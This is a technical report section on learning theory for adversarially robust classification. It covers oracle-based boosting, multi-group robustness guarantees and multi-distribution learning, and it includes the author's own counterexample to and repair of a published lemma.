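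Feige and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, a mixture of the listed classifiers is close to an optimal strategy for the learner. The average of the attacker's distributions is also close to optimal for the attacker. In the threshold example, the attacker can make the high cut-off no better than the low one by presenting the version at position 0 only a little more than one time in nine, and 5% is the most the attacker can get.

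### How close the list comes to the optimum

The proof follows the total weight W of one example's versions. W starts at k if the example has k versions. Let F_t be the share of W on versions that h_t mislabels. Step 4 multiplies W by 1 + ηF_t, so after T rounds

W = k · (1 + ηF_1) · (1 + ηF_2) · … · (1 + ηF_T)

But W is at least the weight of any one version. Pick the version that fooled the most classifiers on the list, and let L be the number it fooled. Its weight is (1 + η)^L, so

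(1 + η)^L ≤ k · (1 + ηF_1) · (1 + ηF_2) · … · (1 + ηF_T)

Now take logarithms and use the fact that ln(1 + a) lies between a − a² and a for any a ≥ 0. Dividing by ηT, and noting that L can't exceed T, gives

L/T ≤ (1/T) · Σ F_t + η + ln k/(ηT)

Increasing η raises one of the last two terms and lowers the other. The weights change too much after each classifier if η is large, and they are slow to concentrate on the most damaging version if it is small. Setting η = √(ln k/T) balances the two terms, which then sum to 2√(ln k/T).

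L/T is the fraction of the list that the attacker can fool with one well-chosen version of this example. To bound its average over the training examples, we need the average of F_t, which is the quantity that the oracle minimised in round t. The oracle's choice did at least as well as the most robust classifier in H would have done. That classifier scores 0 on any example where it labels every version correctly, and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average is at most OPT_S. Hence

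average of L/T ≤ OPT_S + 2√(ln k/T)

The second term bounds the regret, which is how much more the attacker could have gained by always presenting the version of each example that was best in hindsight. This bound depends on the number of versions, k, only through its logarithm, so increasing k from 100 to 10,000 doubles the number of rounds needed for the same accuracy.

If attacks rarely succeed, the regret is smaller. Let λ be the average of L/T. The same calculation with η = √(ln k/(λT)) gives a term of 2√(λ ln k/T), which for λ = 5% is less than a quarter of the general term. But nobody knows λ before running the algorithm.

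Feige and colleagues state a much larger number of rounds, 4|S| ln k/ε², where |S| is the number of training examples. Ahmadi and colleagues remove the factor |S| by averaging the loss over the examples instead of summing it. With 10,000 examples, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the original formula gives 18.4 million rounds, compared with 1,842 without the factor. The later paper also covers infinite hypothesis classes of finite VC dimension, whereas the original guarantee for new data applies only to finite classes.

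### From the list to a majority vote

The bound so far applies to a classifier drawn at random from a mixture, against an attacker who must choose a version before the draw. Double masking requires a single classifier that is right under every pair of masks, but one drawn at random may be wrong under some pairs. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore return the majority vote of h_1 to h_T.

If the vote mislabels a version, at least half the classifiers on the list mislabel it too. So on any version, the vote's loss, which is 0 or 1, is at most twice the fraction of the list that is wrong. This remains true if we take the worst version of each example and average over examples:

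robust error of the vote ≤ 2 · (average of L/T) ≤ 2·OPT_S + 4√(ln k/T)

The argument also works with more than two labels. A wrong label can win only if it gets at least as many votes as the right one, which leaves the right label with at most half the votes.

The vote's robust error depends on how the failures are distributed across examples. Suppose the average of L/T is 10%. If the attacker can fool a tenth of the list on every example, the vote is never wrong. If the attacker can fool exactly half the list on 20% of the examples and none of it on the rest, the vote's robust error is 20% (counting ties as errors). A vote can therefore be far better than its average member or up to twice as bad. Whether an algorithm can avoid the doubling is discussed later.

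*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) uses the same argument for a different list of classifiers. The doubling matters little there because the paper applies the argument in the realizable case, where twice a very small error is still very small. In the agnostic case the doubling applies to OPT itself, and more rounds or more data don't reduce it.

### Theorem 1

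With enough training data, the bound carries over to new inputs. Theorem 1 of Ahmadi and colleagues puts the pieces together. Run the algorithm for

T = 32 ln k/ε²

rounds on a sufficiently large random sample. Then, with high probability over the sample, the majority vote satisfies

robust error ≤ 2·OPT + ε

where both the robust error and OPT refer to the population. (How large the sample must be is a matter for a later section.) With double masking on top, the same limit holds for the robust error against patches.

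For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, ln k is about 4.6 and T is about 14,700 rounds. The 666 masked images need about 20,800. Lowering ε to 0.01 multiplies both round counts by a hundred. Each round makes a complete call to the oracle on up to k versions of every training example, and the rounds must run one after another because each set of weights depends on the previous classifier.

This T makes the regret term 2ε/√32, or about 0.354ε. The published proof mistakenly gives ε/4, which would take twice as many rounds. The theorem still holds as stated, because the regret term, once doubled, takes up 0.71ε of the allowance, and a larger sample can bring the remaining terms within the other 0.29ε. The theorem already allows for this larger sample, since it gives the sample size only up to a constant factor.

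The guarantee of 2·OPT + ε is a great improvement on the factor of k for plain ERM, but it is useful only when OPT is fairly small. PatchCleanser's ImageNet classifier failed on at least one pair of masks for 37.9% of images. Even with a negligible ε, Theorem 1 guarantees a lower rate only if some classifier in H has a robust error below 19%, and nobody knows whether the networks in use include one. The algorithm might do better than its guarantee, but 14,700 rounds of training a large network are impractical, and Ahmadi and colleagues call their result a theoretical proof of concept.

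### What a robust oracle would add

A robust ERM oracle returns the classifier in H with the lowest robust error on the training data, rather than the one with the fewest mistakes. In the threshold example, it would return a low cut-off on the first call. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, study the same kind of attacker, limited to k altered versions of each input. One of their results assumes a robust oracle, which solves the training problem in a single call, without rounds, a vote or the factor of 2. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, this result also requires fewer training examples than Theorem 1.

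The disadvantage is having to assume a robust oracle, which minimises robust loss efficiently. For thresholds, one can try every cut-off and count robust failures as easily as mistakes. For richer classes, an efficient way to minimise mistakes doesn't necessarily provide one for robust loss. In practice, people use adversarial training, which fits a network to the most damaging altered versions that an attack program can find. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats this as a heuristic substitute for a robust oracle. Ordinary network training is also only a heuristic substitute for an ERM oracle, so neither assumption holds exactly for neural networks. But the ERM oracle is the weaker requirement, and Theorem 1 shows that it is enough to get within a factor of about 2 when k is finite.

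### The easier, realizable case

Five years after the work of Feige and colleagues, *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) showed that when some classifier in H has zero robust error, any ordinary learning algorithm for H can replace the ERM oracle, provided that the classifiers it returns come from a class of finite VC dimension. The number of calls to the algorithm grows with the square of log k, and the number of training examples doesn't depend on k.

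Their method is closer to standard boosting. It puts every altered version of every example into one data set and, in each round, uses the learner to find a classifier with a weighted error of at most 1/3. It then lowers the weights of the versions that this classifier labels correctly. After about 112 ln N rounds, where N is the number of versions, at least 5/9 of the classifiers label each version correctly, so their majority vote does too. For 1,000 examples with 100 versions each, that is about 1,290 rounds. An outer layer of boosting repeats the procedure on different subsets of the examples so that the final vote also works on new inputs.

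Realizability makes each round possible. Whatever the weights, some classifier in H has a weighted error of zero, so an ordinary learner can always get below 1/3. This fails in the threshold example. If half the weight is on "yes" versions at position 0 and half on "no" versions there, every classifier has an error of 50%, and this kind of boosting would push the weights toward such conflicts. The algorithm of Feige and colleagues can still continue because it needs only the lowest error available, even if that error is high.

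Montasser and colleagues also prove that some dependence on k is unavoidable for such reductions. For a suitable attacker, any method that assumes only that its learner learns the class in the ordinary sense may need a number of calls to that learner proportional to log k. They cite earlier work by Bubeck and others that gives strong evidence that some problems are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but computationally intractable to learn robustly. The reductions are compatible with this evidence, since a learner that must process every altered version is efficient only if there are not too many of them.

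### Results from 2026

Two papers from late summer 2026 gave new theoretical results on robust learning, both assuming a robust ERM oracle. Montasser uses bagging, a technique from the 1990s. The algorithm draws many random samples from the training data with replacement, calls the robust oracle on each, and takes a majority vote. In the realizable case, the robust error then falls in proportion to d/n, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples. Earlier bounds could be exponentially worse in d. The oracle calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, unlike the rounds of boosting.

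The agnostic algorithm first calls the robust oracle on all the training data to find the largest set of examples for which a single classifier in H is right on every version of each example. It discards the rest and boosts on what remains, as though the problem were realizable. The resulting vote has a robust error of at most OPT plus a term that vanishes as the data grows, with no factor of 2. The threshold example shows why the first call needs a robust oracle. The robust oracle returns a low cut-off that leaves 19 of the 20 examples, whereas an ordinary ERM oracle returns a high one that would leave 11.

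Results progressed similarly for learners that don't know the perturbation set and can only query an attack program. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) first gives a simple algorithm whose guarantee is again 2·OPT + ε, then removes the factor of 2 by a reduction to the realizable case. The reduction requires many oracle calls, because their number includes a term that doubles with every additional training example.

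Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, up to constant factors, robust learning needs no more training examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, in both the realizable and the agnostic settings and for every perturbation map. Their method calls the robust oracle on random subsets, including each training example with probability 1/2, and averages the answers. In the agnostic case, they choose the cut-off for this average using separate validation data instead of fixing it at one half, as a majority vote does. The basic version of the method runs through all the subsets, which takes about a million calls for 20 examples, so the result bounds the data needed but not the computing time.

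The algorithm of Feige and colleagues might be able to replace the robust oracle in these methods. Montasser writes that earlier work with ordinary learners, including that of Ahmadi and colleagues, amounts to building a robust oracle out of weaker parts, and that his results improve on that work when combined with it. This seems right in the realizable case. The agnostic case is less clear, because the first step of his agnostic algorithm requires the true optimum, while Theorem 1 produces a vote that may lie outside H and may have twice the optimal error. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to improve on 2·OPT + ε for a single deterministic classifier when the learner has only an ordinary ERM oracle and makes a reasonable number of calls to it.

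## Reweighting groups so that none is left behind

Theorem 1 limits the average robust error over all inputs, so the remaining errors could all be in one small group. To limit the robust error of the worst group, Ahmadi and colleagues put the algorithm of Feige and colleagues inside a second loop to get Algorithm 2. The inner loop shifts weight among the altered versions of each example, and the outer loop shifts weight among the groups. In the game, the attacker can now choose which group to attack as well as which version of each example to present.

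### The outer loop

Let P_j be the weight of group G_j. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give each of the g groups a weight of 1/g.
2. Divide each group's weight equally among its members, so that an example in G_j gets P_j/|G_j|.
3. Run the inner algorithm with these example weights for T′ = 36 ln k/ε² rounds. Call its output h_t, where t is the number of the outer round.
4. Measure the group robust error R_j(h_t) for every group and multiply P_j by 1 − δ(1 − R_j(h_t)), where δ is a small positive number. Then divide all the group weights by their sum.
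5. Return to step 2, and stop after T = 9 ln g/ε² rounds with a list h_1 to h_T.

In step 3, the weight of an altered version is its example's weight times the version's share within that example.

The better h_t does on a group, the more weight that group loses in step 4. Only the ratios between weights matter after the division, so multiplying each P_j by 1 + δ′R_j(h_t), where δ′ = δ/(1 − δ), gives the same result. This is a graded form of the inner loop's rule, which multiplies a version's weight by 1 + η if the classifier gets that version wrong.

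Each inner run produces T′ classifiers. Ahmadi and colleagues define h_t as the majority vote of these classifiers, but a vote can have up to twice the error of the mixture. Their proof does not account for this, and the next section deals with the problem. From here on, h_t is the mixture. Its robust loss on an example is the largest fraction of the T′ classifiers that the attacker can fool with a single version of that example.

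### Images in several groups

An image that belongs to several groups gets a share from each of them. Its weight is

p_i = Σ P_j/|G_j|

where the sum runs over the groups that contain example i.

Ahmadi and colleagues reach this formula by copying each example into every group it belongs to, which makes the groups disjoint. The inner loop would then give each copy its own version weights. These weights start equal and stay equal across copies, because a classifier that mislabels one version of an image mislabels it in every copy. The oracle therefore solves the same problem if we keep a single copy and add up the shares.

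Copying also leaves OPT_max unchanged, because it doesn't change any classifier's error on any group.

Adding up the shares saves a lot of computation when groups overlap heavily. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second has 18,000 frames and 17,971 stretches of 30 consecutive frames. If each stretch is a group, copying each frame once for every group that contains it would produce 539,130 frames.

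An example that belongs to no group gets a weight of zero, so the algorithm ignores it. A designer who wants some protection for everyone can add a group that contains all the inputs.

### Some rounds on the 1,000 images

In the earlier example, group A has 900 images and group B has 200, with 100 images in both. If each group starts with half the weight, the images get these weights:

| | Weight of each image | Number of images | Total weight |
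|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1/1,800 | 800 | 44.4% |
| B only | 1/400 | 100 | 25.0% |
| Both | 1/1,800 + 1/400 = 11/3,600 | 100 | 30.6% |

A failure on a shared image counts for the most because it raises the error of both groups.

The classifier f has a lower overall error than h, but its errors on A and B are 2.2% and 21%, while h's error is 6% on each. With equal group weights, f's weighted error is 11.6% and h's is 6%, so h is already the better choice in the first round. If the inner algorithm returns h, the group weights stay equal because h has the same error on both groups.

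The inner algorithm is only approximate, however, so it might return f if ε is large. With δ = 0.1, step 4 would then multiply A's weight by 1 − 0.1 × 0.978 = 0.902 and B's by 1 − 0.1 × 0.79 = 0.921. Dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.495 and 0.505. One round changes the weights very little, even though B's error is more than nine times A's.

Equal weights are not always enough. Suppose H contains only two other classifiers: u, with errors of 2% on A and 12% on B, and v, with errors of 9% and 6%. The inner algorithm always returns the one with the lower weighted error. At first the weights are equal, so it returns u, whose weighted error is 7% against 7.5% for v. B then gains weight for 14 rounds, until it holds more than 7/13 of the total, and the algorithm returns v in round 15. After that it switches between the two, returning u in about three of every 13 rounds.

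With two groups and δ = 0.1, the algorithm runs for 69 rounds. The list then contains u 27 times and v 42 times, and its average error is 6.3% on A and 8.3% on B. Both averages are below OPT_max, the lowest worst-group error of any single classifier in H, which is 9% (v's error on A). In a longer run, both averages approach 7.4%.

### Why the limit holds for every group

Some classifier in H has a highest group error of OPT_max, so any weighted average of its group errors is at most OPT_max. The inner algorithm's target is therefore at most OPT_max in every round, whatever the group weights are.

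It comes within 2√(ln k/T′) of that target. The previous section derived this term with equally weighted examples, but the bound behind it holds for each example separately and so for any weighted average. With T′ = 36 ln k/ε², the term equals ε/3, and every round satisfies

Σ P_j R_j(h_t) ≤ OPT_max + ε/3

This alone doesn't protect every group, because h_t might do very badly on a group with little weight. But such a group gains weight relative to the others, and if this keeps happening, it soon dominates the average.

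To make this precise, leave out the division in step 4 and let each group start with a weight of 1. Write M_t for the weighted average of 1 − R_j(h_t) over the groups. Round t multiplies the total weight by 1 − δM_t, so after T rounds the total is at most

g · exp(−δ Σ M_t)

The weight of any one group is the product of its own factors, 1 − δ(1 − R_j(h_t)), and it can't exceed the total. Take logarithms of both, use the fact that ln(1 − a) ≥ −a − a² when a is between 0 and 1/2, and divide by δT. For every group j, this gives

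average of R_j(h_t) ≤ average of the weighted errors + δ + ln g/(δT)

where both averages run over the T rounds. The last two terms bound the regret. With T = 9 ln g/ε² and δ = ε/3, each of them is ε/3. The weighted errors average at most OPT_max + ε/3, as shown above, so for every group

(1/T) · Σ R_j(h_t) ≤ OPT_max + ε

This is Theorem 8 of Ahmadi and colleagues, and it means that the list is multi-robust on average.

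The proof also suggests a way to stop early. After each round, we can subtract the average weighted error so far from the highest average group error so far. Once the difference is 2ε/3 or less, the guarantee holds. In the example with u and v, the theorem's settings for the run correspond to ε = 0.3, which allows a difference of 20 percentage points. After 69 rounds, the difference is about 1 point.

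### What the average guarantee covers

Corollary 9 turns the list into a predictor. For each prediction, the predictor draws one of the T rounds at random, then draws one classifier from that round's inner run. Its expected robust loss on every group is at most OPT_max + ε. This bound holds even if the attacker knows which round was drawn, as long as the attacker chooses a version of the input before the classifier is drawn.

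The draws must also be fresh for each prediction. An example adapted from Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, shows why. Suppose there are 50 groups and 50 classifiers, and each classifier fails on every member of one group and on nobody else. A mixture of all 50 has an expected error of 2% on every group. Anyone who draws a classifier once and keeps it has a system with a 100% error rate on some group. (Larsen and colleagues also show that replacing such a mixture with one equally good deterministic classifier is computationally hard in general.)

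The outer loop also has trouble with groups on which every classifier does badly, such as the speed-limit signs, which have an unavoidable error of 40%. Suppose there are 49 other groups, each with an error of 1%, and ε is 0.1. The speed-limit signs start with 2% of the weight, and their share grows in every round, although no classifier can do better on them. After about 640 of the 3,521 rounds, they have 99% of the weight.

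By then, a classifier with 40% error on each of the 50 groups has a weighted error only 0.4 percentage points above the good classifier's. The inner algorithm's guarantee allows 3.3 points, so it no longer rules out the bad classifier. If the algorithm did return the bad one, the group weights would stop changing, since all the errors would be equal. An exact minimiser would still choose the good classifier, so this may rarely happen in practice, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

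### The cost

The number of oracle calls is the product of the two round counts:

T · T′ = 324 · ln g · ln k/ε⁴

For 50 groups, 100 altered versions of each image and ε = 0.1, the algorithm needs about 3,500 outer rounds with 16,600 inner rounds each, or 58 million calls in total. The calls must run one after another, so at one second each they would take almost two years. Reducing ε to 0.01 would multiply the number of calls by 10,000.

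The number of groups, g, matters much less, because the number of outer rounds, T, grows with the logarithm of g. The 17,971 stretches of video need only two and a half times as many outer rounds as 50 groups do.

For a mixture, most of these oracle calls are unnecessary. Ahmadi and colleagues analyse only the nested loops, but a single loop can update both sets of weights after every call. The version weights change as before. For the group weights, step 4 replaces R_j with the average share of version weight that the new classifier mislabels within each group.

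The two earlier regret bounds apply here because neither depends on how the classifiers were chosen. Whatever the weights, the oracle's weighted error is at most OPT_max, since the best multi-robust classifier in H achieves that. If we add the two regret terms, then after T calls the mixture's robust error on every group is at most

OPT_max + 2√(ln k/T) + 2√(ln g/T)

Bringing this within ε of OPT_max takes 4(√(ln k) + √(ln g))²/ε² calls. In the example, that is about 6,800 calls instead of 58 million, or less than two hours at one second each. The only loss is that the guarantee now assumes the attacker chooses a version without knowing anything about the draw. For large neural networks, however, 6,800 sequential training runs would be far too many.

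### Boosting as a repeated game

Algorithm 2 follows an idea from Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. They study a player who faces the same game many times and keeps a weight on each of n options, lowering the weights of options that do badly. After T rounds, the player's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight by at most

√(2 ln n/T) + (ln n)/T

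This holds whatever the opponent does. If the opponent always makes the best reply, each player's average strategy is close to optimal, which also gives a short proof of the minimax theorem.

Boosting is a special case in which the options are training examples. The opponent is a weak learner, which can always find a classifier that does slightly better than guessing, with a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ. Once the regret falls below γ, more than half the classifiers on the list are right about each example, so their majority vote makes no mistakes on the training data. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, this takes about 1,500 rounds.

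Algorithm 2 has the structure of boosting, with groups in place of examples and the inner algorithm in place of the weak learner. Freund and Schapire's sharper bound and slightly different update would reduce the number of outer rounds needed in the worked example from 3,500 to 1,900. But the agnostic setting has no counterpart to the weak learner's guarantee. A group's error is a rate and may be high for every classifier, so more rounds bring the errors close to the value of the game but no lower.

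### Multi-distribution learning

The same objective without an attacker has its own research field. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, consider a learner who can draw examples from several distributions, such as data from different hospitals. The learner wants a predictor whose highest error over the distributions is close to the lowest that a single classifier in H can achieve. If each group has its own distribution, that lowest value is OPT_max. They also treat the problem as a zero-sum game, and prove that a randomized predictor can keep its highest error to at most OPT_max + ε.

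Their results for finite classes allow any bounded loss, including robust loss. However, the later algorithms that rely on an ERM oracle would need one that minimises robust loss. The inner loop lets Ahmadi and colleagues avoid assuming they have such an oracle.

The field mainly studies how many training examples are needed. The learner can ask for more examples from whichever distribution needs them, whereas Ahmadi and colleagues assume one random sample drawn in advance. A case adapted from *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows why this helps. There are 100 distributions, and some classifier in H is perfect on all of them. One distribution needs d examples, ten need d/10, and 89 need d/100, but the learner doesn't know which is which.

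A learner that must draw all its examples at once needs about d from each distribution, or 100d in total. With three rounds, it can draw d/100 from each, then d/10 from each of the 11 still unsolved, and finally d from the last one, for a total of about 3d. With two rounds, the total is about 11d.

In the agnostic setting, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao settled how much data is enough for finite classes, but for classes of VC dimension d there was a gap between the amount their method needed and the amount they could prove necessary. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) posed closing this gap as an open problem in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) closed it up to logarithmic factors late that year in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

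| Method | Examples needed | With d = 100, g = 50, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each distribution, drawn in advance | dg/ε² | 500,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | (d + g)/ε² + dg/ε | 65,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + g/ε² | 1,005,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + g)/ε² | 15,000 |

The third method looks poor here because, when ε is 0.1, it is worthwhile only with more than about 1,000 distributions. The last row matches the lower bound. Learning one distribution takes about d/ε², or 10,000, examples, and the other 49 together add only about 5,000.

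At about the same time, *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) reached the same bound up to an extra factor that grows more slowly than any power of g/ε. According to Zhang and colleagues, Peng's algorithm takes exponential time even with an ERM oracle, while theirs is efficient with one.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm resembles Algorithm 2 with a single oracle call in place of the inner loop. It raises the weight of distributions with high error and returns a mixture of all the classifiers. Earlier methods of this kind drew new data in every round, but this one keeps the old data and draws more for training only when some distribution's weight has at least doubled since the last draw. The amount of data then depends on the sum of each distribution's highest weight over all rounds.

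Zhang and colleagues prove that this sum grows only with powers of logarithms, whereas it could be as large as g if every distribution held nearly all the weight at some point. A distribution needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to rise from below an eighth of the weight to a quarter, and at most eight can hold an eighth or more at once. The whole run lasts about (ln g)/ε² rounds, so only a few distributions can ever reach a quarter. A finer version of the argument covers smaller weights.

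All these algorithms need new data many times, which is slow if someone has to collect it. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao show that in the agnostic setting, about √g rounds of collection are enough and the total amount of data does not increase, both up to logarithmic factors. They also give evidence that using far fewer rounds would require a different kind of algorithm.

In the realizable case, about (d + g)/ε examples are enough, which is 1,500 in the table's example. If labels are wrong at random a quarter of the time, the number of examples needed for a single distribution still grows only as 1/ε. The most recent result, proved by Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, is that the number grows faster than 1/ε for several distributions with such noise, even when the learner may return a different classifier for each one.

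A learner who shares data between distributions must still check the result on each one. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε takes about 1/ε² examples per distribution, unless learning that distribution separately takes fewer. In the example, the requirement rises from 1,500 to about 6,000, of which 5,000 are for checking.

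## Turning many classifiers into one, and what it costs

A mixture that draws a classifier at random from Algorithm 2's list has an error of at most OPT_max + ε on every group, but only if the attacker chooses an altered version before the draw. This is not enough for double masking, so Ahmadi and colleagues also combine the list into one deterministic classifier by majority vote. The majority vote's guarantee is weaker by a factor of 2, and its published proof has a gap. A small change to the algorithm fixes the proof. Whether any efficient algorithm can avoid the factor of 2 is an open question.

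### The order of moves

Recall the three classifiers that each misread a different version of the speed-limit sign. Their mixture fails one time in three against an attacker who chooses a version before the draw, but every time against one who sees the draw first. For a list h_1 to h_T and an input x with label y, the two success rates are

attacker first: max over z of [ (1/T) · Σ 1[h_t(z) ≠ y] ]

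draw first: (1/T) · Σ [ max over z of 1[h_t(z) ≠ y] ]

where z runs over U(x) and the sums run over the list. The second rate can be up to k times the first, and the inner algorithm controls only the first.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) analyses attack and defence as a game in which the attacker maximises the expected error of a mixture of classifiers, without seeing which one will be drawn. Under the paper's assumptions, for any deterministic classifier there is a mixture that outperforms it. The paper builds such a mixture by adding a second classifier that is the best response to the optimal attack on the first. This advantage disappears if the attacker sees which classifier was drawn, because the mixture's robust error is then the average of its members' robust errors, and the best member alone would do at least as well.

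Double masking needs one classifier that is right under every pair of masks, so the defender is in the weaker position even if the attacker knows nothing about the draw. If the defender draws one classifier per image, the chance that it fails on some pair is the second rate rather than the first. Drawing a new classifier for each masked image is no better. If each of the 666 pairs independently has a 1% chance of a wrong label, all the labels are right only about 0.1% of the time.

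Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. Suppose a sticker on a road sign fools a tenth of the classifiers in the list, and a car picks one at random for each frame. In one second of video at 30 frames a second, the car has a 96% chance of misreading the sign at least once. If the sticker looked the same in every frame, a majority vote of the classifiers would be right every time.

A deterministic classifier has advantages even when there is no attacker. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, point out that random predictions make a system harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce. Two identical people can also get different predictions purely by chance.

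### The guarantee for a vote

Theorem 10 of Ahmadi and colleagues covers the majority vote of the classifiers h_1 to h_T that the outer loop returns. On every group, the vote's robust error is at most

2(OPT_max + ε)

which makes it 2-multi-robust. The proof counts failures. Suppose a group has 200 images and the list has 100 classifiers, whose robust errors on the group average 6%. Together they fail 1,200 times. If an attacker can fool the vote on an image, at least 50 classifiers mislabel the same version of it, so that image accounts for at least 50 of the failures. There can be at most 24 such images, or 12% of the group.

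In general, the classifiers in the list fail at most T(OPT_max + ε)|G_j| times in total on group G_j, and each image on which the vote fails accounts for at least T/2 of these failures. The vote therefore fails on at most 2(OPT_max + ε)|G_j| images in the group, which gives the theorem.

This count is correct if the average robust error of h_1 to h_T on each group is at most OPT_max + ε. But in the paper, each h_t is a majority vote over the classifiers from one run of the inner algorithm, so the average bound depends on a false claim about these inner votes.

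### The gap

The claim in Lemma 6 is that the robust error of h_t, averaged over the groups using the current group weights, is at most OPT_max plus a small allowance. The proof bounds the vote's robust loss by the average error of its members under the worst choice of versions, but it leaves out a factor of 2 that the proof of Theorem 1 includes at the same step. This diagnosis, the counterexample below and the repair after it were worked out for this report, not taken from a published source.

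The counterexample has three images in one group, each with an original and one harmful version. H contains three classifiers, a, b and c, which label all the originals correctly. On the harmful versions, a is right only for image 1, b only for image 2 and c only for image 3. Each classifier has a robust error of 2/3, so OPT_max is 2/3.

The table below shows the first rounds of the inner algorithm with η = 0.1. The first three percentage columns give the harmful version's share of each image's weight, and the last three give each classifier's weighted error.

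| Round | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | a | b | c | Oracle returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | a (tie) |
| 2 | 50.0% | 52.4% | 52.4% | 34.9% | 34.1% | 34.1% | b (tie with c) |
| 3 | 52.4% | 52.4% | 54.8% | 35.7% | 35.7% | 34.9% | c |
| 4 | 54.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 36.5% | a (tie) |

After three rounds, every harmful version has gained weight twice, so the shares are equal again and the cycle repeats. How the oracle breaks ties changes only the order within a cycle. Each cycle contains every classifier once, whatever the value of η.

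With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, the inner algorithm runs for 2,496 rounds and returns each of the three classifiers 832 times. On each harmful version, 832 of the returned classifiers are right and 1,664 are wrong. The vote therefore fails on all three images, and its robust error is 100%. Lemma 6 would limit this error to 70% (2/3 + ε/3).

Theorem 8, the guarantee for the average of the list, also fails on these images if h_t is a vote. Suppose two groups each contain all three images. The groups always have the same error, so their weights never change, and every outer round returns a vote that fails on all three images. The theorem holds if h_t is the mixture, which has an error of 2/3 here, so the previous section used the mixture.

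Theorem 10 survives the example, because its limit of 2(2/3 + ε) is above 100%. But its proof no longer supports a factor of 2. With the missing factor restored, the weighted error of each inner vote is at most 2(OPT_max + ε/3). The outer loop's regret adds 2ε/3, and the final vote doubles the total, so the limit on each group becomes

4·OPT_max + 8ε/3

which is less than 4(OPT_max + ε).

A vote of votes can fail even when most of the classifiers are right, much as a party can win most districts with a minority of all votes. Suppose three runs return three classifiers each, and one version of an image fools two classifiers in each of the first two runs and none in the third. Two of the three inner votes are wrong, so the final vote is wrong, although five of the nine classifiers are right. With longer runs, an attacker who can fool just over a quarter of the classifiers may be able to fool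 the vote of votes. It is unclear whether Algorithm 2 ever distributes errors this badly, so Theorem 10 may still be true as stated.

### The repair

Two changes restore the factor of 2. The outer loop updates the group weights with the mixture's loss instead of the vote's, and the final predictor is a single majority vote over every classifier from every inner run.

Suppose there are T outer rounds with T′ classifiers each. For a version z of an example with label y, let q_t(z) be the fraction of round t's classifiers that mislabel z. Let ℓ_t(x), the mixture's robust loss on the example, be the maximum of q_t(z) over the versions in U(x). The proof then has three steps:

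1. *Each group.* With the mixture's loss in the update, the previous section's proof applies. For every group, the average of ℓ_t(x) over the group's members and the rounds is at most OPT_max + ε. The guarantee that this proof needs for examples with unequal weights, Lemma 5 of Ahmadi and colleagues, concerns the mixture, so the gap does not affect it.
2. *Each example.* Let q(z) be the fraction of all T·T′ classifiers that mislabel z, which is the average of q_t(z) over the rounds. The maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima. So the largest q(z) for an example is at most the average of ℓ_t(x) over the rounds.
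3. *The vote.* As with a single run, the robust loss of the vote over all T·T′ classifiers is at most twice the largest q(z), and so by step 2 at most twice the average of ℓ_t(x). Averaging over the members of a group and using step 1 gives a robust error of at most 2(OPT_max + ε).

The repair needs no additional oracle calls, because the algorithm already has the classifiers from each inner run and only has to count how many of them mislabel each version.

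But for 50 groups, 100 versions and ε = 0.1, the resulting vote has 58 million members, and each prediction would require running all of them. The single loop from the previous section needs only about 6,800 oracle calls and bounds the mixture's robust error on each group directly, so the last step gives the same guarantee with a vote of about 6,800 classifiers.

Sampling at random from the list can further reduce the number of classifiers in the vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves a similar result for a different definition of loss. It fixes several draws of a randomized classifier in advance and takes their majority vote. The number of draws it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of options open to the attacker.

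For multi-robustness, suppose there are 10,000 training images with 100 versions each. If a version fools at most 40% of the list, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on random averages, the chance that at least half of n sampled classifiers mislabel it is at most exp(−0.02n). With n = 921, the chance that this happens for any such version among the million is at most 1%. So with probability at least 99%, the sampled vote fails only on images with a version that fools more than 40% of the list, and its robust error on every group is at most 2.5(OPT_max + ε). Sampling raises the factor from 2 to 2.5 but reduces the number of classifiers needed for each prediction from 6,800 to about 900.

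### Whether the factor of 2 is necessary

With unlimited computing time, an algorithm can achieve β = 1 on the training data by going through all the ways that classifiers in H label the altered versions and picking the one with the lowest worst-group error. It is an open question what an efficient algorithm can achieve.

Any proof that uses only the mixture's error must lose a factor of 2. Suppose group A contains one input labelled "yes", group B contains one labelled "no", and an attacker can change either input into z. H contains two classifiers, which label both original inputs correctly but give z different labels. An even mixture of them has a robust error of 50% on each group. A deterministic classifier must give z one label, so its robust error is 100% on one of the groups. This doesn't settle the question for β, because OPT_max is also 100% here. To do better than 2, a proof would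 have to use the fact that some single classifier achieves OPT_max.

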